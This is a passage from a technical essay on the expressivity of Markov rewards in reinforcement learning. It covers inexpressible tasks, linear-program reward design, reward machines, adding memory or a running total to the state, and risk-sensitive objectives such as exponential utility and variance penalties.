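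In the other counterexample both states matter. Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state. Suppose that either action takes him to the other state, so that he alternates forever. Write V₁₂ for the value of taking the first action on the left and the second on the right, and so on. Alice accepts the policies 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22. If the left state pays x₁ or x₂, depending on the action, and the right state pays y₁ or y₂, then

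Vᵢⱼ = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²)

and therefore

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

The sum test from the two-choice example applies here. If policies 12 and 21 are both optimal with value v, the right-hand side must sum to 2v. Neither term on that side can be more than v, so both must equal v, and the two policies that Alice rejects are also optimal. The looser version of the task fails too, because two numbers can't both be larger than two others if the pairs have the same sum.

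The general reason is that, by the Bellman equation, the best action on the right doesn't depend on what Bob does on the left. If one optimal policy takes the first action on the right and another takes the second, both actions are best there, and Bob can combine either with any best action on the left. Abel and colleagues note that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor doesn't help. The same argument applies if Alice ranks two-step trajectories with different actions above those with the same action twice.

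The looser version does help with some tasks. Suppose Alice rejects only 22, the policy that takes the second action in both states. If the other three policies must have equal values, the sum implies that 22 has that value too. But if their values may differ, she can give a reward of 1 for the first action in either state and 0 for the second. Then 11 does best, 12 and 21 do less well, and 22 gets no reward.

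*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an exact condition for the strict version. If Bob might start in any state, a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if there is a list of allowed actions for each state such that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to these lists. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, all optimal policies for a given reward have the same action values, so the highest-valued actions in each state form the lists.

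The condition excludes the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. This task has four acceptable policies, one for each direction. A reward that made all four optimal would make every direction optimal in every square, so on a grid of nine squares, all 262,144 deterministic policies would be optimal. The condition also excludes tasks that require randomness. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, since always playing rock would be optimal too.

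A reward on the given states can single out two deterministic policies as acceptable only if they differ in exactly one state. If they differ in more, combining their actions from different states gives a third policy that the same reward would also make acceptable. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies. Each differs from 8 of the other 80 in exactly one state, so a randomly chosen pair has a one in ten chance of meeting this condition.

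### Finding a reward or proving there is none

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a reward for Alice's task whenever one exists. For each policy, it first computes how often Bob takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P( Bob is in state s and takes action a at step t )

The value of the policy is then the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions. Alice knows every ρ, so only the rewards are unknown, and "this policy is better than that one" is a linear inequality in the rewards. A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can handle many such inequalities at once.

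For a set of acceptable policies, the program requires all acceptable policies to have equal values and to exceed the values of their unacceptable neighbours by at least a margin ε. It then maximizes ε, with an upper limit on the rewards because doubling them all would double ε. If the largest ε is positive, the program has found a suitable reward. If it is zero, no such reward exists. In the example with different actions, the constraints require V₁₁ + ε and V₂₂ + ε to be at most the value shared by policies 12 and 21. Adding these constraints gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ V₁₂ + V₂₁. Since V₁₁ + V₂₂ equals V₁₂ + V₂₁, ε can't be positive.

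The neighbours are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. Checking these is enough, because Bob can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing his action in one state at a time without ever lowering his value. Such a path can't leave the acceptable set, because it would have to pass through a neighbour, and every neighbour is worse than every acceptable policy. So an optimal policy is acceptable. A path that starts at an unacceptable policy must pass through a neighbour to enter the acceptable set, so the unacceptable policy is no better than that neighbour, and every acceptable policy is better than it.

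With four states and three actions, a single acceptable policy has eight neighbours, far fewer than the 80 policies it has to beat. (The paper's bound on the number of neighbours leaves out the number of states, but the true count still grows slowly enough for the proof.) The computation takes polynomial time, so it stays manageable as the problem grows. For an ordering of policies, though, the time is polynomial in the length of Alice's list, which may itself be enormous. This also requires that Alice can use any numbers as rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard for policy orderings if each reward has to be 0 or 1.

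Alice can look for one reward that works in several environments by combining their constraints, but there may be none, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In an example from Abel and colleagues, the first action keeps Bob where he is and the second moves him to the other state. In a second environment, these effects are swapped. Alice wants Bob to take the first action in state A and the second in state B. If he does, he ends up staying in A in the first environment and in B in the second, so a reward that depends only on the state can't work in both. Rewarding the actions themselves would. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar failures exist for rewards on actions, but their proof doesn't cover that case.

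### Random tasks and a grid world

The counterexamples don't show how common such tasks are. Abel and colleagues randomly generated sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each data point, and used the linear program to find the share that a Markov reward could express. The standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed.

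The share was below 100% in nearly every case. It fell as the sets got larger and, most strikingly, as the acceptable policies became more different from each other, which fits the argument about mixing. The looser version allowed clearly more tasks than the strict one. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used, but they conclude that inexpressible tasks are more than contrived corner cases. That is true of random sets, but the policies in a random set need not have anything in common, while those a person would accept usually share a purpose. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into the problem.

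Abel and colleagues also tested whether Bob could learn from a reward that the program had designed. In the grid with the goal and the fire, the agent slipped 35% of the time and moved at right angles to the direction it chose. Alice accepted two very cautious policies. Under these, an agent next to the fire chooses a direction in which no slip can land it in the fire, and waits for a slip to carry it onward. They ran Q-learning for 250 episodes of ten steps each and averaged the results over 50 runs. With the designed reward, Q-learning quickly learned one of the acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on behaviour slightly different from either.

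The usual reward describes a less cautious task, so that gap doesn't make it worse. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the faster learning is unsurprising, because the designed reward already contained a lot of information about what to do in each square.

### Whether the counterexamples are reasonable goals

Bowling and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, reply that both counterexamples violate conditions they impose on goals. In their account, preferences over policies come from preferences over what the policies bring about. Two policies that differ only in a state Bob never reaches produce the same distribution over histories, so a goal can't favour one over the other. Pitis's axiom about unrealizable actions also excludes such preferences, as Abel and colleagues had pointed out.

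This reply seems right for goals about outcomes, but Alice might also want a delivery robot that would brake for a child, even on a course where no child can appear. If she thinks a child might appear, the transition probabilities should include that chance, which makes the state reachable. If she is certain that none will, her preference is about what the robot would do if one did, and nothing that happens on the course can satisfy or frustrate it.

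The task of choosing different actions violates temporal γ-indifference, the fifth axiom in the Markov Reward Theorem. As with the repeat goal, Bob's choice in one state reverses the ranking of his choices in the next, but a discount can only shrink the difference between them. Bowling and colleagues add that recording Bob's earlier actions in the state resolves the problem.

This reply identifies the axiom that Alice has to give up, but unlike the point about unreachable states, it doesn't show that anything is wrong with her goal. The two policies she accepts produce different events from the two she rejects, and someone could sensibly want variety. Whether a rational agent may give up the axiom is a separate question.

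The two papers also test different things because Abel and colleagues keep the discount factor fixed, while Bowling and colleagues let it vary. The task in which Alice rejects only 22 has the same form as the goal of going left at least once, so the same rewards and discounts now let her give the other three policies equal values and 22 a lower one.

Abel and colleagues, however, don't require a ranking of every lottery, so some reward can express a task even when the agent's preferences break the axioms. For example, the balance goal violates additivity, but it is expressible as an ordering of trajectories because plain sums of rewards can put its four trajectories in the right order.

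### Several objectives, caution and possibility

Skalse and Abate study kinds of tasks that people use in practice. Like Pitis, they consider the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones, but they fix the discount factor.

A designer may have several rewards and rank policies by their expected returns on each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does. For example, a planner might have three ways to send food to two villages. The first plan delivers 4 tonnes to the north village only, the second delivers 4 tonnes to the south village only, and the third delivers 1 tonne to each. A planner who cares most about the village that gets least prefers the third plan. But if the score is a weighted sum of the tonnes each village gets, with any positive weights, the first two plans average twice the third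 plan's score, so at least one of them beats it.

Except in degenerate cases, a weighted sum of returns also can't represent the objective of a planner who counts how many targets a policy meets, maximises one return once another has reached a threshold, or gives one return strict priority. For strict priority, Shakerinava and colleagues use vectors of rewards instead of single numbers. Skalse and Abate's theorem resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Their theorem covers only the lotteries over outcomes that some policy produces, whereas Harsanyi's covers all of them, so a critic can't avoid its conclusion by refusing to rank lotteries that no policy can produce.

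Skalse and Abate also prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have a return that is a strictly concave function of another's, such as its logarithm. A cautious designer might want such a reward so that high returns count for less. Under the original reward, a policy that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected return of 5.5, and so beats one that earns 5 for certain. For these values of γ, two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories the same way have returns that can differ only in zero point and unit.

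The proof uses timing much as the traveller's choices used probability. Let γ be 0.5, and let transitions x, y and z have rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6. Repeating z forever gives a return of 1.2. So does repeating the pattern x, y, y, x, because

(1 + 0.125) / (1 − 0.0625) = 1.2

A second reward that ranks trajectories the same way must also make these two trajectories equal. Its reward for z must therefore lie six tenths of the way from its reward for y to its reward for x, as under the first reward. When γ is at least 0.5, for each reward between those for x and y, some pattern of x and y matches it, so the second reward can differ from the first only in scale.

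This argument requires that transitions can follow one another in any order, so the theorem covers all sequences, including those the environment makes impossible. If there is only one route to each state, as in a branching tree, a second reward can transform the returns in any way. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because designing such a reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not carry over to another environment. But states that record the whole past always form such a tree, so their result is about rewards on the given states.

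They also discuss what they call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep a way back open, whether or not it uses it. For any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this, for example with a penalty for entering any state from which there is no way back. But the designer would have to work out which states those are, and the list changes with the environment. No single Markov reward can express a modal task in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

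This limitation is weaker than Alice's, because a modal task always has a Markov reward in a single, fully known environment, while her task of choosing different actions has none even there. But the designer can no longer state the goal without knowing the world, which is what made rewards attractive in the first place. Skalse and Abate argue that this matters for safety. An agent trained in a simulation may do better to avoid not just dangerous states but also states from which it could quickly get into danger, in case the real risk is higher than the simulated one. They sketch, but did not test, a learning method in which the agent also estimates how well it could perform certain side tasks, such as returning to the start, and the reward depends on those estimates.

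### Rewards compared with other languages

If Markov rewards are too limited, a designer could specify the goal in another way. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways to specify a goal. They call one at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

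Their list includes reward machines, linear temporal logic and average reward per step. Reward machines switch between several reward functions as certain events occur, which gives rewards a limited memory. In linear temporal logic, the goal is a statement about the whole trajectory, built from terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and the agent maximises the probability that the statement is true.

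One example shows that these languages differ in which tasks they can express. An agent starts in a home state, and at each step it can stay or leave for a second state, from which it can never return. A policy leaves with some fixed probability at each step. The goal is never to leave, and all policies that are certain to leave eventually count as equally bad. For the two kinds of reward in the table, the agent gets 1 for every step it begins at home.

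| Chance of leaving at each step | Probability of never leaving | Long-run average reward | Discounted return, γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 9.91 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving makes leaving certain in the long run, so the logical statement and the average reward both drop from 1 to 0 as soon as the chance is above zero. A discounted return changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly. If it gave the same value to every policy with a positive chance of leaving, it would also have to give that value to the policy that never leaves. No choice of rewards or discount factor avoids this, and reward machines have the same limitation because they discount too. The goal closely resembles the vow that loses all its value if broken once.

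Temporal logic, in turn, can't express some tasks that Markov rewards can. A statement is either true or false of a trajectory, so in an environment without chance it can't rank three deterministic policies in strict order, which Markov rewards often do easily. Average reward also can't express some of the tasks that Markov rewards can, because it ignores early events. Reward machines can express every task that Markov rewards can, as well as others that Markov rewards can't.

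Some languages on the list, such as an arbitrary ranking of the lotteries over trajectories that policies produce, can express everything the practical ones can. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no general method could optimise these efficiently, though they did not study how hard each language is to use. They also compare only Markov policies, including randomised ones, and some results change if policies may depend on history. Two history-dependent policies can have the same discounted count for every transition and still receive different amounts of reward from a reward machine, because its rewards also depend on the order of events.

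Subramani and colleagues ask how much there is to gain from the most expressive languages. Suppose an environment has finitely many trajectories and a designer judges policies only by the lotteries they produce. Then any ranking that no trajectory utility function can reproduce must violate independence or continuity. The goal of never leaving home can be expressed without violating either. If utility is 1 for trajectories that stay at home and 0 for all others, an agent that maximises expected utility satisfies all four VNM axioms.

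## Adding memory to the state

Some goals that have no Markov reward on the given states have one when the states include more information. Bowling and colleagues relied on this when they suggested recording Bob's earlier actions in the state. This technique, called state augmentation, changes only what counts as a state, not the environment or the agent's preferences.

The repeat goal in the two-choice example is the simplest case. A second L has to earn 1 after L and 0 after R, although both first moves lead to the same middle state. We can fix this by splitting the middle state into M-left, for an agent that went left, and M-right, for an agent that went right. The reward is then 1 for L in M-left and for R in M-right, and 0 for everything else.

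| Trajectory | Middle state | First reward | Second reward | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LL | M-left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LR | M-left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL | M-right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RR | M-right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The returns equal the utilities, so they rank both gambles and certain outcomes correctly. Backward induction also works again, and it gives the start and both middle states a value of 1. The best policy depends only on the current state. It still earns 1 if the first move goes wrong one time in ten, whereas "always go left" earned 0.9 in that case.

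The agent's preferences still depend on its first move. This no longer violates memorylessness, because that axiom applies only to histories that end in the same state, and L and R now end in different ones. For the same reason, the sum test no longer applies.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why an agent might need memory. The agent may not see everything that affects what happens next, or the task itself may depend on what the agent has already done. A chess program needs memory for the first reason, since the legal moves depend on whether the king has moved. Splitting the middle state into M-left and M-right is an example of the second. The same things happen after both states, so the split doesn't improve any prediction and only allows the reward to differ between them.

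### Which pasts to keep apart

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis gives a general construction. He groups two histories together if they end in the same state and the agent ranks all later policies the same way after both. Each group becomes one new state. For the repeat goal, this splits the middle state as above. If the agent makes twenty choices in a row and wants to repeat its first move as often as possible, there are still only two groups at each later step, because the moves in between don't affect what it wants next.

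The balance goal, in which R halves an account, is different because the agent prefers L as its second choice whatever it did first. The construction therefore does not split the middle state, and a multiplier of 0.5 after R accounts for the smaller stakes. Recording the balance in the state makes plain sums work too. The reward for R is then −0.5 from a full account and −0.25 from a half-full one, and the totals are correct for all four trajectories. Memory can therefore replace a variable discount, but it requires more states.

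For the groups to work as states, two histories in the same group must also stay grouped together whenever the same events follow both. Haskell's version of the construction includes this condition explicitly. Pitis warns that there may be uncountably many groups even if the environment has finitely many states. This can happen only if there is a continuum of actions, such as every possible steering angle. With finitely many actions, there are only countably many finite histories, and so at most countably many groups.

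The construction shows that suitable states exist, but carrying it out requires knowing the agent's preferences after every history. In practice, designers choose a kind of memory first and then ask which goals it can handle.

### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a finite automaton called a reward machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as events occur. A labelling function lists the relevant events in each transition of the environment. The machine's next state u′ depends on those events and its current state u. Each internal state has its own reward function, and the agent chooses actions based on the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment.

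One of their examples is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine needs two internal states and an end:

| Internal state | Event | Next internal state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coffee | Reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Reaches the office | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Either | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

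Any other event changes nothing and earns 0. A robot that goes straight to the office earns nothing and can still fetch the coffee. Because the same step into the office earns 0 on one visit and 1 on another, the reward is Markov on the pair of location and internal state but not on location alone. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that these pairs form an ordinary MDP in which every policy has the same expected return as before, so standard methods such as Q-learning apply. An agent that can also inspect the machine can learn more from each step by working out what reward the same step would have earned in the other internal state.

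In a variant of the office task from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for three sub-tasks if it does them in the right order. Here the machine only has to track how many sub-tasks the agent has completed.

A machine with one internal state gives an ordinary Markov reward. Machines with more states can distinguish histories by any finite list of regular expressions, which are the patterns that a device with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. For example, a machine with 51 internal states can count visits to a room up to fifty, but no finite number of states is enough to count them without limit.

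### Recording the total so far

Many goals depend on the past only through an amount, such as how much the agent has earned or eaten. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add this amount to the state and call it the stock. They credit the technique to work by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011 on avoiding bad outcomes, and note that Kreps outlined something similar in 1977. After a reward r, the stock changes from c to

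c′ = (c + r)/γ

Dividing by γ keeps past and future rewards in the same units. When the agent moves on by one step, the weight of the next reward rises from γ to 1, so the stock of rewards already collected must grow by the same factor. After t steps, the initial stock plus the whole discounted return therefore equals γᵗ times the sum of the current stock and the discounted return still to come.

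Suppose an agent should collect exactly three apples, and rewards are not discounted. The stock starts at −3, each apple adds 1 to it, and the utility of a final stock c is −|c|. Let the reward at each step be the change in this utility. Each of the first three apples brings the stock closer to zero and earns 1, and each later one takes it further away and earns −1, so the agent stops at three. If the stock starts at −2, the same policy stops at two. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this method to train a single agent on the video game Pong that could reach a range of final scores, depending on the initial stock they gave it.

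The method also applies to hunger, where the value of food depends on how much the animal has already eaten. In 2011 Keramati and Gutkin designed a reward for an animal that tries to keep its internal condition near a set point. The construction for stocks produces the same reward automatically.

With discounting, not every utility works. A utility f of the total has a Markov reward on the state and stock if, for every c,

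f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for some α that is below 1 whenever γ is. (In endless processes f must also not be arbitrarily steep.) The condition is there because the stock gives the total only up to the factor γᵗ, so shrinking every amount by γ must not change how the agent ranks gambles. The apple utility passes, with α equal to γ, while an exponential utility fails. If the number of steps is limited, one can avoid the condition by also recording γᵗ. The state then determines the actual total, and the change in f at each step serves as an undiscounted reward.

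### The price of memory

A reward machine multiplies the number of states by the number of its internal states, and the increase may be small or large enough to make the problem intractable. The table counts the states in which the agent must choose in the earlier environment, which has twenty choices between L and R and where the action doesn't affect the next state.

| What the state records besides the step | Decision states | A goal that rewards can then express |
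| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20 | Go left as often as possible |
| The first move | 39 | Repeat the first move as often as possible |
| The number of left moves so far | 210 | Finish with exactly ten left moves |
| Every move so far | 1,048,575 | Any utility for each trajectory |

Some ordinary goals require adding a lot of memory to the state. If a survey robot gets less reward for revisiting a site, the state has to record which sites it has visited. With 20 sites there are 2²⁰ possible records, so a map of 100 squares needs about 105 million states.

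A single number can also store a lot of information about past rewards. If each of twenty steps earns 0 or 1, the undiscounted total has only 21 possible values. With γ at 0.9, each of the 1,048,576 possible reward sequences has a different total, so the exact stock amounts to a complete record of the rewards. A learning program can benefit from the stock only if it treats nearby values alike.

The designer also has to know in advance what will matter. This is hard for the assistant that gives career advice, because nobody can tell in February which remark will matter in March. Even for robots, Shehab and colleagues describe writing a reward machine by hand as laborious and error-prone, since it requires both the rules of the automaton and a way to detect each event. *RM-VLM* (2026) aims to reduce this work by turning task descriptions in ordinary language into reward machines that take their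 events from images, but the description still has to mention whatever the person cares about.

### Inferring and learning the memory

Shehab and colleagues infer the reward machine from an expert's behaviour, without any information about the rewards, the events or the machine's internal states. Their method looks for pairs of histories after which the expert acts differently in the same environment state. The machine must be in different internal states after the two histories in each pair, so a program for solving logical constraints searches for all the machines and labellings that meet this requirement. This resembles Pitis's grouping, with the expert's choices as evidence of what the expert wants.

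The tests used a grid of 16 cells where the robot sometimes slips. In one task, the expert patrols four rooms in a fixed order. Histories of up to nine steps were enough to recover the true machine and the layout of the rooms, apart from the names, but storing the 414 million pairs to keep apart took 24.76 gigabytes. A more selective version, which queries the pairs that divide the remaining candidate machines most evenly, needed 0.147 gigabytes and found the right answer in 29 of 30 trials. In a warehouse task, where the robot alternates between a pickup and a drop-off point, it succeeded in all 15 trials.

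These results assume that one knows exactly how likely the expert is to take each action after each possible history, which nobody knows about a person. The number of steps guaranteed to be enough is the number of cells times the square of the largest number of internal states allowed. For the patrol, that is 256 steps. Shehab and colleagues present the work as a foundation rather than a finished practical method.

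An agent can also learn from rewards how to update its memory. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), the agent has a small set of internal states. One neural network updates the internal state using the last action and the new observation, and another chooses an action from the internal state alone. Training adjusts both networks to increase the reward. The usual alternative is to train the memory to predict future observations.

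Kar and colleagues compared their method with two such alternatives on five tasks, with ten runs of a million steps each. It did better on all five, although its results fluctuated a lot, especially in the two navigation tasks. In each task the agent needs memory because it can't see part of the situation, such as the wear on a machine, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about goals that depend on the past. Their theory covers rewards that depend on the whole history, but it guarantees only that training approaches a point where small adjustments stop helping. A much better memory might still exist.

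*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) shows how learning a memory can fail. In one task, an agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent needs to remember the route. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. A reward machine with a single state can produce that reward, even though the agent needs a lot of memory to earn it reliably.

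Five kinds of neural network with memory succeeded in only 14% to 20% of attempts. A bonus for unfamiliar observations raised two of them to 56% and 63%, while two others stayed below 20%. When the researchers replaced the bonus with a small reward for each step of progress along the path, the two best networks reached 75% and 67%. Equally frequent rewards for stepping on familiar tiles left all five at 7% or less, so frequent rewards helped only when they depended on what the agent had to remember.

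### If the state may be the whole history

If the number of steps is limited and the state contains every earlier state and action, any trajectory utility function can be written as a Markov reward. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the utility of the whole trajectory. It depends only on the latest transition, because the latest state contains everything before it. Memorylessness requires the agent to rank futures the same way after any two histories that lead to the same state. The agent can't violate this requirement here, because different histories always lead to different states.

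Once the state can include the whole history, the claim that an MDP can represent every goal is true but has little content, because over a finite number of steps no preferences that satisfy the VNM axioms could be a counterexample. Letting the reward depend on the whole history had the same effect, and adding memory only moves the history from the reward into the state. Abel and colleagues noted that history-based rewards raise the question of whether the state has to change as well.

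Most of the practical advantages disappear too. The designer again has to supply a separate number for each trajectory. The agent can't reach the same state by two routes, so it can't reuse what it learned on one route on another. Kar and colleagues accept that an internal state large enough to represent every history could reproduce any history-dependent policy, but they aim to find a much smaller state.

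When a process never ends, even a state that records the complete history can be insufficient. Suppose a trajectory is worth 1 if the agent goes left infinitely often and 0 otherwise, and suppose some rewards add up to the right number on every trajectory. If the agent keeps going left, its running total must at some point exceed ⅔. If it then keeps going right, the total must at some point fall below ⅓, and going left again must bring it back above ⅔. An agent that alternates in this way forever goes left infinitely often, but its running total never settles at 1. So no such rewards exist, whatever the state records.

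For finite processes, the claim can be false only if we restrict what the state may include. The strictest restriction allows only what is needed to predict the future. Under that restriction, the repeat goal is a counterexample, and so is caring about yesterday's promise to go left.

A looser restriction allows a memory whose size stays fixed however long the process runs, as reward machines do. This rules out the goal of finishing with as many left moves as right ones when the number of moves has no fixed limit. After n left moves, the agent needs n more right moves than left ones from then on, so it must distinguish every value of n, and a finite memory has too few states to do that.

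One can also restrict what the memory contains. If the state records only the step and the number of left moves, it is the same after LR as after RL, so no reward on it can express the goal of repeating the first move. An exact discounted total could reveal the order of the moves, so it matters how precisely the state records a quantity. If the memory can contain only what the agent has observed, a cleaning robot that can't see the sleeping guest gains nothing by remembering more of what it saw.

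With any of these restrictions, we can measure how much memory a goal needs by counting Pitis's groups. The repeat goal needs one extra bit. An MDP could still be a useful model of a person's preferences if they needed a few hundred groups, but if almost every history needed its own group, the model would be no simpler than a list of trajectories and their utilities.

Even if the state includes a complete record of the past, the agent's preferences still satisfy the VNM axioms, because an expected sum of rewards is always the expected value of some trajectory utility. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that an objective on the distribution of returns has an equivalent reward on the state and stock only if the objective is an expected utility. Other objectives can also depend on how the other possible trajectories would have turned out, which the agent's memory of its own trajectory doesn't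 include.

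## Attitudes to risk and limits on averages

People call two kinds of agent risk-averse. The first maximises the expected value of a concave function of the return, so each extra unit of return adds less utility than the last. This function assigns a utility to each trajectory, so the agent satisfies all four VNM axioms. The second judges a policy by the whole distribution of returns it produces, for example by subtracting a penalty for their spread. This score need not be the expected value of any utility function over trajectories, and the agent's preferences may violate the independence axiom.

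Both kinds of agent may refuse the same gamble, so a single choice isn't enough to tell them apart. But adding memory to the state can make an MDP fit the first kind, though not the second.

### Curved utilities of the return

Suppose an agent's utility is √G, the square root of its undiscounted return. It can take a reward of 1 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 3. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain reward gives a utility of 1 and the gamble gives ½ × √3, about 0.87. If it has already earned 1, the certain reward gives √2, about 1.41, and the gamble gives ½ × √1 + ½ × √4 = 1.5. The agent should therefore refuse the gamble when it has nothing and accept it when it has 1. Its ranking of futures depends on its past, which violates memorylessness, so it can't choose well without knowing its total so far.

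Exponential utility avoids this problem. Let u = 1 − exp(−λG), where a larger λ means more aversion to risk. If the first transition has a reward of r and the rest of the trajectory brings a return of G′, then G = r + G′, and

1 − exp(−λ(r + G′)) = ( 1 − exp(−λr) ) + exp(−λr) · ( 1 − exp(−λG′) )

The last bracket is the utility of the rest of the trajectory, so the expression has the form that memorylessness requires, with a step reward of 1 − exp(−λr) and a multiplier of exp(−λr). Past rewards scale the differences in utility between later choices without changing which choice is best.

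For example, if λ is about 0.69, exp(−λG) halves with each extra unit of return. With nothing earned so far, the certain reward of 1 has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has 0.4375. With 1 already earned, the utilities are 0.75 and 0.71875. The gap has halved, but the certain reward still has the higher utility, and this holds for any total already earned. A loss of 1 has a multiplier of 2, but the theorem of Bowling and colleagues allows discounts of at most 1, so it covers this utility only if no reward is negative.

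The balance goal, in which each R halves an account's balance, uses the same function with the opposite attitude to risk. If each R counts as a loss of 1, the balance is exp(λG), with the same λ. That is why an agent with this goal preferred a 40% chance of LL and a 60% chance of RR to a certain LR, even though the gamble brings more halvings on average.

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, introduced exponential utility to MDPs. They used the certain equivalent of a lottery, which is the sure amount that the agent considers just as good. For the gamble on 0 or 3, it is about 0.83. They assumed that adding the same amount to every prize adds that amount to the certain equivalent, so an agent that already has 1 values its total prospects at 1.83. They computed the best policy for processes of finite duration by working backwards. For processes that never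 end, they adapted Howard's policy iteration to find the fixed policy with the highest certain equivalent gain.

No other smooth curve has this property. If a past total of c never changes the ranking of later gambles, then u(c + x) must be a rescaled and shifted version of u(x), so

u(c + x) = a(c) + b(c) u(x)

Differentiating with respect to x shows that the slope of u at c + x is b(c) times its slope at x, whatever the value of x. Only straight lines, for which b(c) is always 1, and exponentials have this property. With any other curve, the agent generally has to include its running total in the state, unless it can reach each state with only one total.

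The drawback of this convenience is that the attitude to gambles of an agent with exponential utility cannot depend on its wealth. It refuses the same bets whether it has a million dollars or nothing, and probably few people behave this way.

Discounting also makes the best choice under exponential utility depend on time. If G = r + γG′, the exponential of the later part is exp(−λγG′), so the agent judges its future with a risk aversion of λγ instead of λ, and after t steps with λγᵗ. With γ = 0.9, an agent offered the same choice at different times takes the certain 1 if up to three steps have passed, and the gamble if four or more have. It has to keep track of time, but not of its past rewards. *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (Jaquette, 1976) showed that optimal policies for exponential utility with time preference exist but need not be stationary, meaning that the best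 action in a state can change over time.

Skalse and Abate's theorem against curved utilities also covers exponential ones, but it doesn't contradict the derivation above. They start from a discounted return and require the new reward to use the same fixed discount factor, whereas the derivation starts from an undiscounted return and uses a multiplier that varies with the reward.

### Penalising variance

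When λ is small, the certain equivalent under exponential utility is close to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. With λ at 0.1, the gamble on 0 or 3 has a certain equivalent of 1.388, and the approximation gives 1.3875. An agent that maximizes this approximation instead of expected exponential utility satisfies different axioms.

Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two chance outcomes are equally likely and the agent maximises its mean return minus λ times the variance of that return, with λ now 4.

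| Rule for the second reward | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always take 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Offset the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat the first reward | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

The best rule is to take a reward of 1 if the first reward was 0, and a reward of 0 if it was 1. No Markov policy can follow this rule if the state at the second choice doesn't record the first reward. Randomising doesn't help, because it adds variance. The best Markov policy therefore always takes 1, and it scores 0.5.

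An ordinary MDP always has an optimal Markov policy, so Bowling and colleagues rightly infer that one of their conditions must fail. They name only their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and propose adding memory to the state. The latest revision of the paper keeps this diagnosis, although it also links independence to risk aversion in general terms.

The diagnosis is incomplete, because the variance penalty also violates independence. A sure return of 1 scores 1 and a sure return of 0 scores 0. Mixing each equally with a sure 0 turns the sure 1 into an even chance of 1 or 0, which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 and scores −0.5. The sure 0 is unchanged and still scores 0, so the ranking reverses. This agent would turn down a free lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 1 or nothing.

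The example also violates independence. Considered alone, a return of 2 is better than a return of 1. By independence, an agent that has offset a first reward of 1 should therefore gain by taking another 1 in that case and leaving the other case unchanged, but its score falls from 1 to 0.5.

Memorylessness, however, holds because putting the same reward in front of two lotteries raises both means equally and leaves both variances unchanged, so their ranking never changes. Temporal γ-indifference fails, but it corresponds to memorylessness only for agents that satisfy the VNM axioms, which this agent does not.

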